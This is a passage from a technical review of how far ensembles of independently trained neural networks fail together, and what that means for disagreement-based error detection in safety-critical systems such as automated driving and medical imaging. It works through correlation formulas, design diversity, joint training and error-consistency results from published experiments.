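| θ = 0.5 on 10% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 0.47 | 2.5% | 0.31% | 94% |
| θ = 1 on 2.4% of inputs, about 0.026 elsewhere | 0.47 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 51% |
| θ = 1 on 4% of inputs, about 0.01 elsewhere | 0.79 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 20% |

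If each of the five members has a 5% error rate and all inputs are equally difficult, all five are wrong together with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If instead every network trained with this recipe fails on the same 4% of inputs and has an error rate of about 1% on the rest, each member is still wrong about 5% of the time. But all five are now wrong together about 4% of the time, which is more than 100,000 times as often.

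The two middle rows have the same error rate and correlation, but all five members are wrong about eight times as often in one as in the other. Measuring ρ from pairs of members is therefore not enough to calculate how often a larger ensemble fails together. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubt that one correlation coefficient can represent joint failures whose probability varies with the input.

The middle rows also show when extra members help. Each additional member halves the chance that all are wrong on an input with θ = 0.5, but makes no difference when θ = 1. The ensemble's rate of joint errors therefore can't fall below the share of inputs on which the recipe always fails, however many members it has.

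θ(x) measures only whether the answer is wrong, not how confident the network is. All five members could give the same wrong answer with low confidence, in which case a separate check on total entropy might still raise an alarm.

### How often two training runs disagree

Estimating θ(x) directly would require many training runs and labelled test data. An experimental regularity gives a rough estimate of E[θ²] for some tasks. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that when two networks learn from separate datasets, they disagree on about as many test inputs as either one gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues found nearly the same result when both networks learned from the same data with different seeds. They call it the generalization disagreement equality:

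E[Dis(h, h′)] = E[error(h)]

Averaged over training runs, two networks disagree about as often as one network is wrong. This was surprising, because networks that have seen the same examples might be expected to agree much more often. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, changing only the starting weights. On average, the networks were wrong on 33.7% of test images, and pairs disagreed on 30.7%. Networks trained on separate images were wrong on 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%. Researchers still use the approximation, for example in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025).

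The equality makes it possible to estimate an error rate without labelled test data, but it has a less welcome consequence for a comparator. With two classes, the disagreement rate is twice the difference between the error rate p and the joint error rate, which here is E[θ²]. Setting it equal to the error rate gives:

2(p − E[θ²]) = p

E[θ²] = p/2

Suppose each of two members is wrong with probability p, and both are wrong with probability p/2. The second member then misses half of the first one's errors. If the system uses the first member's answer, half of the alarms are also false, because the second member is wrong alone as often as the first is.

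Greater accuracy doesn't improve this detection rate. If each network is wrong on 5% of inputs, both are wrong on 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. If each is wrong on 1%, both are wrong on 0.5%, which is 50 times the expected 0.01%. A comparator that catches half of the errors is still useful, but with independent errors it would catch 95% in the first case and 99% in the second.

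With more than two classes, both networks can be wrong and still disagree. Let b be the probability that both are wrong and s the probability that both give the same wrong label. Then:

Dis = 2(p − b) + (b − s) = 2p − b − s

Since s can't be larger than b, it follows that s ≤ p − Dis/2 ≤ b. For Jiang and colleagues' networks with different starting weights, p − Dis/2 is about 18.4% of test images. So when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong at least 54% of the time, and the comparator would have caught at least 45% of the first network's errors.

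The 54% is far above the 2% for Knight and Leveson's programs, but part of the difference comes from the networks' high error rate. If their errors had been independent, the second network would still have been wrong 34% of the time. With that rate taken into account, ρ was at least 0.31 for the networks. On this evidence, changing the seed produced much less independence than having different students write the program.

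### The calibration assumption

Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds if the ensemble is well calibrated. Here the ensemble means all the networks the recipe could produce, each with one vote. If it is calibrated, then among the inputs on which a share q of the networks vote for class 0, class 0 is correct for exactly a share q.

Inputs in this group that belong to class 0 contribute q(1 − q) to its error rate, because a share 1 − q of networks get them wrong. Those that belong to class 1 contribute (1 − q)q. The group's error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), which is also the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree. The equality holds within every such group, and so across all inputs.

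This assumption rules out errors shared by every possible network. If all of them predict the same class, calibration requires that class to be correct, so θ(x) can never equal 1. Nearly all networks can still share an error. Suppose 95% of networks predict the same class on each input in a group. Calibration implies that this class is wrong for 5% of the group. On each of those inputs, five randomly trained members all make the error with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

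The equality can also hold when the ensemble is not calibrated. The third row of the table above satisfies it, even though all the networks give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of inputs. On the other inputs, two networks disagree more often than either one errs, and the two effects cancel out. Nakkiran and Bansal found both kinds of input in practice, so a match between the overall rates doesn't show that unanimous errors are rare.

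Kirsch and Gal criticised using calibration to justify the equality, because checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels, and with those labels a developer could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this circularity to their list of caveats after reading a draft of the critique. Kirsch and Gal also note that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty, including noise in the data, so it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

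They then used 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to test whether calibration stays stable. Calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, even when the test images resembled the training data. It was worse on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but includes images from ImageNet. However, the gap between the error and disagreement rates levelled off, and errors rose almost in proportion to disagreement. Disagreement was therefore still informative about error, but calibration didn't explain why.

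To test the equality on unfamiliar data, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately in most cases. It failed for those trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) offered an explanation that doesn't assume calibration. They compared the patterns, or features, that 20 networks learned from random subsets of CIFAR-10. More networks learned a feature if it was common in the images, and pairs of networks that shared more features tended to share more mistakes. Even for pairs that shared few features, the number of shared mistakes was at least 35% of the pair's average number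 of mistakes.

In their simplified model, a network classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise guesses. Images with only rare features can then be difficult for many networks at once, and networks that have learned similar features tend to guess alike. This is one way θ(x) could vary across inputs even though the training runs are independent.

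The model predicts that the equality will fail if the mix of common and rare features changes. To test this, Jiang, Baek and Kolter sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how blue they were, divided them into five equal groups, and trained networks on each group separately. In all five groups, the networks agreed more often than they were right, by 5 to 10 percentage points. The training and test images came from the same group each time, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the gap. In the middle group, the networks were wrong on 41% of images but disagreed on only 31%, so when one of a pair was wrong, the other was also wrong at least 62% of the time.

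## The case for designing diversity into the members

Networks trained alike tend to share mistakes, and some engineers and researchers argue that changing only the random seed does little to prevent this. They recommend changing the training data, the architecture, the training objective or the sensor, because each affects which inputs are hard for a network. An input that one member gets wrong may then be easy for another.

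Safety engineers already reason this way about other equipment. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes nuclear plants that guard against shared design faults by running diverse protection channels in parallel, each able to trigger a safe shutdown. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus forced differences between versions of the A320's flight control software, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on them. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps guard against mistakes in the requirements.

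### Two difficulty functions

Eckhardt and Lee's model has one difficulty function because every version comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed versions to come from different development methods. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a version made by method A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same probability for method B. The same averaging over inputs as in Eckhardt and Lee's model gives:

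P(both fail) = E[θ_A · θ_B] = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the mean failure rates of the two methods. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A negative covariance means the two fail together less often than independent channels would. With a single method, the covariance becomes Eckhardt and Lee's variance term.

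Suppose half of a car's inputs come from daytime and half from night. A network made by method A has a 1% chance of failing on any daytime input and a 9% chance on any night input. Method B has the opposite weakness. Each method then has a 5% error rate overall, but the pairs behave differently:

| Pair of members | Both wrong | One member's errors detected, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Both from method A | 0.41% | 92% |
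| Independent failures, for comparison | 0.25% | 95% |
| One from A, one from B | 0.09% | 98% |

Mixing methods can help even when they share a weakness. If method B instead fails on 3% of daytime inputs and 7% of night inputs, both methods fail more often at night and the covariance is positive. The mixed pair is then wrong together on 0.33% of inputs, which is more than if their failures were independent but less than for two networks from method A.

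The formula permits a negative covariance between failures but doesn't guarantee one. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) overstate this result in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, where they write that different difficulty functions will make failures negatively correlated. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues consider rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

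A weaker guarantee does hold. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, its average can't be negative either, and expanding the square gives:

E[θ_A · θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2

So a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, but it can fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. If method B failed on 20% of inputs both by day and at night, the covariance with method A would be zero, but the mixed pair would be wrong together on 1% of inputs, compared with 0.41% for two networks from method A.

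The theory also supports diversity more strongly when channels are compared than when they vote. A comparator can miss an error only when every channel is wrong. For systems that fail only in that case, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, a developer should use all the available methods and spread them as evenly as possible. With five channels and three methods, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC. No such rule holds for a majority vote among three channels. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which three different methods give a less reliable vote than one method used three times.

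Nobody can afford to write enough versions of ordinary software to measure θ_A and θ_B. Networks are cheaper to produce, so a developer can train many by each method and count how often they fail together.

### Separate data, architectures and starting weights

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic made such measurements in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), because uncorrelated errors would greatly reduce the test data needed to show that an automated car is safe. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. The two networks in each pair could share or differ in their training images, their architecture (two or three convolutional layers) and the rule for drawing their starting weights. The researchers tried all eight combinations, ten times each.

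Only changing the training images had much effect on ρ, the correlation between the networks' errors. On CIFAR-10, ρ was 0.73 or 0.74 when the networks learned from the same images, and 0.65 or 0.66 when they learned from two sets with no images in common. On letters, the same change lowered ρ from 0.71 to 0.57 or 0.58. Changing the architecture or the initialization rule moved ρ by no more than 0.01. Statistical tests rejected independence of the errors for every combination.

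The networks with separate data were also less accurate, by about 1.5 percentage points on letters and 6 on CIFAR-10. This is puzzling, because Gottschalk and colleagues say they gave every network half of the training images to keep the comparison fair. The lower accuracy also changes what the lower correlation means for a comparator. The table below combines their correlations with their error rates for the two extreme cases, networks that shared everything except their random draws and networks that differed in all three respects.

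| Task and design | Error rate of each network | ρ | Both wrong | If one is wrong, the other is too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything shared | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 74% |
| Letters, everything different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, everything shared | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, everything different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 26% | 77% |

On letters, the more diverse pair was wrong together just as often as the similar pair. The comparator would have caught a larger share of errors, but only because each network made more errors that the other did not make. On CIFAR-10, joint errors became more common. A lower ρ alone therefore doesn't show that a design has removed any silent failures.

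The experiment was a weak test of architecture, since the two designs differed by a single layer. Its result for data is harder to dismiss. Two random halves of one collection share the same source, the same labelling habits and the same missing rare cases, so there is little reason to expect models trained on them to fail on different kinds of image.

Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether the correlation depends on confidence. They summed the entropy of the two networks' predictions for each image and sorted the images by that sum into eight equal bins. For networks with shared data, the correlation was about 1.0 in the most confident CIFAR-10 bin and 0.26 in the least confident. On letters, it stayed near 1.0 through the first five bins and fell to 0.45 in the last.

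Taken at face value, these figures mean that when both networks were confident, they misclassified exactly the same images, the worst possible result for a comparator. But confident bins hold few errors, so a few images can determine the correlation. Some mislabelled test images might be enough to produce these values, because both networks would confidently contradict the same wrong label. If a network makes no errors in a bin, its errors have no variance and the correlation is undefined. Gottschalk and colleagues don't say how they scored such bins. The downward trend is more believable than the values of 1.0, since it continues through the least confident CIFAR-10 bins, where errors should be common.

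Developers also often vary the training data to test a model by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts and train five networks, each leaving out a different part for testing. Many medical imaging groups then reuse the five networks as an ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of uncertainty in medical image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or lesions. Ten used cross-validation networks as members, and seven of those called the result a deep ensemble.

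Kirscher and colleagues then compared five cross-validation members with five members that shared all the training data and differed only in their seeds. They used pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina. Both kinds of ensemble outlined the organs about equally well. To detect failures, the researchers ranked cases by how little the members' outlines overlapped. They scored each ensemble by the average error in the remaining cases as they referred more of the doubtful ones to a person, so a lower score is better.

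| Images | Cross-validation members | Seed-only members |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Abdominal CT | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Retinal photographs | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The seed-only members did slightly better on all three, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They were also better calibrated, and that difference was significant on every dataset. On images from other hospitals or with unusual pathology, neither kind of ensemble was consistently better at detecting failures.

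This is evidence against cross-validation splits, an easy way of adding diversity, but not against using different data in general. Each cross-validation member trained on 20% fewer images than a seed-only member, which may explain its poorer calibration. Any two of them also shared three-quarters of their training images. On the CT scans and the retinal photographs, however, uncertainty from the cross-validation members matched disagreements among human annotators more closely than uncertainty from the seed-only members did. Varying the data changed what the ensemble's uncertainty measured, but it helped more with finding ambiguous images than with finding wrong answers.

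### Training members to differ

If separate data leave the errors correlated, a developer can try to reduce the correlation directly by adding a term to the training loss. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that applies whenever one network gets a training image wrong. The other network then pays a cost that grows with the probability it gives to the same wrong label. For networks 1 and 2, the penalty on one image is:

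−[network 1 wrong] · ln(1 − p₂(ŷ₁)) − [network 2 wrong] · ln(1 − p₁(ŷ₂))

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. ŷ₁ is network 1's chosen label, and p₂(ŷ₁) is the probability that network 2 gives to that label. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts in training. The penalty suits a comparator well because it discourages identical wrong answers but allows different ones. The error correlation ρ does not distinguish between these two cases, so it may understate how much the penalty helps detection.

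With two networks trained on handwritten letters, a moderate penalty (λ = 7.5) reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the averaged prediction by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. A penalty of λ = 200 brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%. The moderate penalty worked best where the networks were already unsure. It reduced the correlation from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least confident bin of letters, but the correlation stayed at 0.96 or higher in the four most confident bins. On CIFAR-10 it had some effect in the confident bins too.

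Gottschalk and colleagues repeated the test with five networks. The next table rearranges their results to show the effect of a comparator that flags an image whenever any two labels differ. It would flag every image in the "some right, some wrong" column and perhaps some in the last column.

| Training of the five networks | Mean ρ | All right | Some right, some wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
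| Separately | 0.67 | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| Together, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Together, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 30% | 63% | 7% |

With λ = 10, the share of images that all five networks got wrong fell from 4% to 3%, but the number of alarms roughly doubled. With λ = 100, the share rose to 7%, even though the correlation was lower. The networks' accuracies had spread out to between 39% and 91%, and the weakest networks often erred on the same images. Another loss, which penalised the correlation itself, made it negative but improved the ensemble even less.

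Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found a similar trade-off on a much larger scale. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, and used four different measures of diversity that they could reward or penalise during training. One of these measures is the mutual information that comparators use as a disagreement score. Another is the gap between the members' average loss and the loss of their averaged prediction:

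D = mean member loss − ensemble loss

The results depended on network size. Rewarding diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in 29%. Penalising diversity was usually harmless for large networks, with 74% of 149 ensembles performing at least as well as they did without the penalty.

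Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the share of predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 99%. They can't disagree more unless at least one of them moves probability to a wrong class. If one drops to 60%, the average falls to 89%. Large networks make many confident, correct predictions, so a reward for diversity mostly affects predictions with no error to fix. Small networks are wrong or unsure more often and have more to gain. If this explanation is right, large ensembles that estimate a number could benefit, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirmed this prediction.

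They measured accuracy, loss and calibration, but not how well the ensembles detected errors. A drop in accuracy could be worth accepting if the alarm became more reliable, but one of their tests suggests that it wouldn't. They took the test images on which rewarded ensembles disagreed most and checked how an ordinary ensemble had classified them. As they increased the reward, the ordinary ensemble had classified a larger share of these images correctly. A comparator would mostly raise false alarms on such images. Training can't confine the extra disagreement to future errors unless we already know where those errors will occur.

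### Joint training and learner collusion

Another approach is to train the members jointly by minimising the loss of their averaged prediction, since that is the prediction the developer wants to be accurate. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) showed that joint training gave lower ImageNet accuracy than separate training, by 4 to 14 percentage points across eight architectures. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

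The gap D explains why. The ensemble loss equals the mean member loss minus D, so minimising it rewards diversity automatically. For numerical predictions with squared error, D is the members' variance around their own average:

D = (1/M) · [(f₁ − f̄)² + … + (f_M − f̄)²]

Suppose two members both predict 10. If one shifts to 15 and the other to 5, their average is still 10 but D rises from 0 to 25. The shifts add no information about the input and make each member worse on its own. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, though the networks don't plan it. Gradient descent produces these opposite shifts because they cancel out in the average.

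To test the explanation, Jeffares and colleagues used a weight β that moves smoothly from separate training at β = 0 to joint training at β = 1:

loss = (1 − β) · mean member loss + β · ensemble loss

On four numerical prediction datasets, the members' diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and then rose sharply as β approached 1, often far above the ensemble's actual error. Much of this diversity consisted of constant offsets between the members' predictions and the ensemble's. Subtracting each member's average offset typically removed about half of the diversity without changing the ensemble's predictions. Removing some members at random also raised the error steeply near β = 1, because the remaining members' offsets no longer cancelled out. On image classification, the jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between training loss and test loss.

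Collusion would damage a comparator more than it would the averaged prediction. If two members always differ by 10, a threshold of 5 raises an alarm on every input, and a threshold of 15 misses genuine disagreements of 12. Subtracting the constant offsets would fix this case, but not shifts that vary between inputs.

The damage occurs mostly near full joint training, so a mild version may be safe. Rosales and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same mixture of losses at β = 0.2 and tested them on images with four kinds of corruption, including drawn lines and water-drop patterns. On three of the four, this ensemble was clearly more accurate than ensembles trained with an explicit penalty for similar predictions. Abe and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with the gap D used mathematically the same mixture. On uncorrupted images, their three ResNet-18 networks scored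 71.5% with separate training, 71.1% at β = 0.5 and 70.2% at β = 0.9.

### Dividing the inputs among members

A reward for diversity trains all the members to solve the same task in different ways. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues gave the members different tasks. They trained a network on German road signs and then a separate checking network to predict whether the first network's answer would be right. If the checker predicts an error, the image passes to a second classifier, which specialises in such images and has its own checker. A third classifier works in the same way. If every checker predicts an error, the system gives no answer and can start a safety measure, such as slowing down.

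The first classifier alone was wrong on 37.5% of the 12,630 test images. The full system was wrong on 7.9%, was right on 64.1% and gave no answer on 28.0%. Most of the improvement came from the first checker, which held back 4,038 of the classifier's 4,738 errors, along with 1,234 correct answers. The two specialised classifiers then answered 1,739 of the held-back images and got 1,436 of them right.

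This system never compares two answers to the same image, so it provides no evidence about disagreement. It does show that one network can learn to detect another's errors. However, the starting classifier was weak, and Aldomà and colleagues report no test on unfamiliar images, where the checkers might fail along with the classifiers.

### Mixed architectures

Ensemble members can have different architectures without being less accurate. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,400 ensembles from networks of similar quality, using 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. At the same level of member performance, ensembles with mixed architectures usually did slightly better than ensembles with one architecture. But the best ensembles contained the strongest networks, and these made nearly identical predictions. This was also true on shifted and corrupted images.

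If the goal is accuracy, the advice is to choose better members and not worry about diversity. The implication for detecting errors is less clear. Strong networks agree more often partly because they are right more often, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they share a larger fraction of their remaining errors.

Rosales and colleagues provide better evidence that architecture changes which inputs are hard. When they drew lines across ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76% to 35%. A small vision transformer of about the same size, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other, fell from 81% to 55%. On the altered photographs, it also beat a convolutional network that had three times as many parameters and was more accurate on clean images. Corruption therefore affects the two families differently, as designed diversity requires,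 but these averages don't show whether the transformer fails on different photographs or only on fewer.

They then combined 14 models into all 364 possible groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed more tended to gain less over their best member, and a majority vote usually did worse than that member alone. On corrupted images, the members' average accuracy predicted the gain better than any measure of diversity. A majority vote does worse when a strong model is grouped with two weaker ones, as happened with Machida's classifiers.

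Rosales and colleagues made a comparison that bears directly on detection, between an ensemble of three architectures and one of three ResNet-50 networks trained to make different predictions. They measured how evenly the members' labels were spread, with 0 meaning full agreement, and scored correctly and incorrectly classified images separately.

| Ensemble and images | Spread when right | Spread when wrong |
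|---|---|---|
| Mixed architectures, clean | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Trained to differ, clean | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Mixed architectures, lines | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Trained to differ, lines | 0.31 | 0.69 |

In both ensembles, members disagreed much more when the ensemble was wrong, and mixing architectures widened the difference slightly. But corruption tripled the disagreement on correct answers, so a threshold chosen on clean images would raise many more false alarms on corrupted ones. The comparison didn't include an ensemble whose members differed only in their seeds, so it can't show how much the different architectures improved error detection.

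Rosales and colleagues proposed measuring diversity by which pixels most influence each member's decision, since two networks can reach the same correct label from different evidence. They suspected that differing predictions are the wrong target, because two members that are both right have to agree. In the groups of three, diversity in the influential pixels was associated with larger gains in accuracy. However, their attempt to reward it during training was unstable, and the best run reached only 63.7% accuracy.

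### Different views and sensors

All the ensembles described so far in this section give every member the same image. If mud covers the part of a road sign that distinguishes it from another sign, no architecture or loss function can recover the missing information from that image, but a different view given to another member might still contain it.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. They rotated each digit to five angles, flattened each view into an image, and gave each of five networks a different angle. The average error correlation was about 0.25, far below the 0.67 for five separately trained networks on letters.

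The individual networks were much weaker, with accuracies between 70% and 82%, but their averaged prediction was right on 89% of digits. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of digits, roughly 30 times the rate of about 0.1% expected if their errors had been independent. Adding the penalty for shared errors brought no further benefit.

This is the most encouraging result for designed diversity, but it lacks a control. Gottschalk and colleagues did not report results for five networks that all saw the digits from the same angle. The letters also differ from the digits in difficulty and number of classes, so some of the fall in correlation may come from the change of task. The comparator would also have raised alarms too often to be practical. All five networks were right on only 39% of digits, so at least 58% would have raised an alarm. In a real vehicle, each sensor's network would have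 to be accurate enough on its own for disagreement to be uncommon.

Cameras, radar and laser scanners differ more than five views of one digit do, because they rely on different physical effects. Fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera may leave the radar return intact. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this is a good reason to expect physical sensor failures to be less correlated. They argue that it doesn't extend to design faults in the software that processes the readings, because the developers of both channels may find the same situations difficult. Training data can cause the same problem in networks. If annotators label the camera images and copy those labels to the matching radar data, any pedestrian they overlook is unlabeled in both training sets.

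## How different independently trained networks are as functions

The views first differ on how much a new random seed changes a network. Those who think disagreement between members detects errors expect a new seed to change the network's answers wherever the training data don't determine them, while critics of the redundancy analogy expect the networks to be near-duplicates.

### Weights and outputs

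Comparing the members' weights doesn't show how different they are as functions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, so two networks can have weights that look unrelated and still compute the same function. Researchers therefore compare networks in function space, by their outputs on the same inputs.

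Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the weights and outputs of trained networks. They trained three designs of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They also trained the most accurate design on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and a larger network on ImageNet. The weights of networks with different seeds were essentially orthogonal, meaning that their cosine similarity was near zero. This is unsurprising, because the starting weights are random and long lists of random numbers are almost always close to orthogonal. The more informative result was that networks with different seeds disagreed in their predicted labels much more than snapshots of one network from different points in its training did.

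Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal outputs. The straight line between two trained networks' weights crosses barriers of high loss, but earlier researchers had found curved paths that avoid them. Fort and colleagues followed such a path from one network to another and found that the predictions changed along the way, even though accuracy stayed almost constant.

### New seeds and variations on one solution

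To compare networks of different quality, Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the error rate, since less accurate networks can disagree more. They then compared networks trained from new random seeds with those produced by four methods that use less compute because they get varied networks from a single training run. One method was dropout, and another took steps in random directions from the trained weights. The other two fitted a Gaussian distribution to the weights from the last part of training and drew new weights from it.

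Networks trained from new seeds disagreed more at a given accuracy than those produced by any of the four methods. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The table gives the disagreement for each method, using Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' measure, the divergence of the members' predictions from their average.

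| Source of the networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps from one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

A seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. When Fort and colleagues varied these separately, each added some disagreement between the networks' predictions, but the starting weights added more. Even with both fixed, two runs on a graphics processor ended with slightly different predictions, because these processors don't always perform their arithmetic in the same order. On Google's TPU chips, the repeated runs gave identical networks.

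These results help explain why ensembles did better than dropout in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. But they compare ensembles with weaker methods, and safety engineers need a comparison with independent failure. Fort and colleagues supply one in an appendix. Suppose two networks each have accuracy a on a task with C classes, err independently, and choose their wrong labels at random. They then disagree at the rate:

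2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² · (C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first term covers inputs on which exactly one network is right, and the second covers inputs on which both are wrong but give different labels. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, the sum is 0.189, or 1.89 times the error rate. Fort and colleagues report that even networks trained from new seeds stayed below this limit.

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The networks' disagreement rate was only 0.91 times their error rate, whereas independent errors with random wrong labels would have given a ratio of 1.63.

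### Error consistency

Disagreement between networks depends on whether they err on the same inputs and, when they do, whether they choose the same wrong label. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) isolated the first factor with a measure called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's judgements, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong.

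Let o be the share of inputs on which two networks are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is:

e = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the excess over this expectation, as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

A κ of 0 means that the networks' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that the networks err on exactly the same inputs. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs and both are wrong on 7%. They are both right or both wrong on 94% of inputs, whereas independent errors would give 82%, so κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. When two networks are equally accurate, κ equals the error correlation ρ, so the formulas that use ρ also apply to κ.

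Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with each other and with people. They used altered pictures, such as silhouettes, line drawings, and photographs with the surface texture of a different object. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. On the pictures with the wrong texture, κ was 0.71 between a standard ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections, modelled on the primate visual system. It averaged 0.33 between two people and only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person.

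The highest value for any pair, 0.793, came from two networks of different design, with 18 and 121 layers. The exact figure is uncertain because it is based on only 160 line drawings. But Geirhos and colleagues suggested from the general pattern that ensembles of such networks might be less effective than one would like.

A person may therefore be a more independent second channel than another network. This still seems to hold for models trained on very large collections of web images, although the contrast is smaller. *LAION-C* (2025) tested such models on distorted images and found that their error consistency with people was between 0.15 and 0.45.

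### Images that every network gets right or wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, asked which training choices make networks err on different images. They started with ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, and trained variants, most of which differed from it in only one way, such as the starting weights, the order of the data, the learning rate, the optimizer or the architecture. One variant differed only in allowing small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic.

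The networks were tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Error consistency was around 0.7 whatever was changed, and a different architecture had about the same effect as the arithmetic variations. At this consistency and the networks' average error rate of 31%, a second network is also wrong on about 79% of the images that the first gets wrong.

Meding and colleagues then overlaid the results of 13 variants, whose accuracy averaged 69.05%. The last column of the table shows the results expected if the networks erred independently and every image were equally hard.

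| Result for the 13 networks | Observed share of images | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 48.2% | 0.8% |
| Some right, some wrong | 37.5% | 99.2% |
| All wrong | 14.3% | 0.00002% |

If errors were independent and all images equally difficult, the chance that all 13 networks would misclassify at least one of the 50,000 images would be about 1%. Meding and colleagues found roughly 7,150 such images, which account for about 46% of an average member's errors (14.3% of all images, out of an error rate of 30.95%). They also tried two smoother distributions of difficulty, in which most images are easy and progressively fewer are harder, but neither reproduced the observed pattern. That pattern requires many images at both extremes, where the difficulty function θ(x) is close to 0 or 1.

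A comparator that checked all 13 labels would have caught at least 54% of an average member's errors. It would also have raised false alarms on about 21% of all images, where that member was right but at least one other was wrong.

The 14.3% is an upper limit on shared confident errors. Meding and colleagues recorded only whether each network was right, so the figure may include cases where the networks chose different wrong classes or had low confidence.

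The 13 networks are also not quite a deep ensemble. Most of them shared the base network's starting weights, and two differed from it only by training one or ten epochs longer. This probably matters little, because networks with new starting weights were about as consistent with the base network as the others were.

The pattern remained even when Meding and colleagues repeated the analysis with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. The models included a network that judges images from small patches, a vision transformer, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%.

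### The images in between

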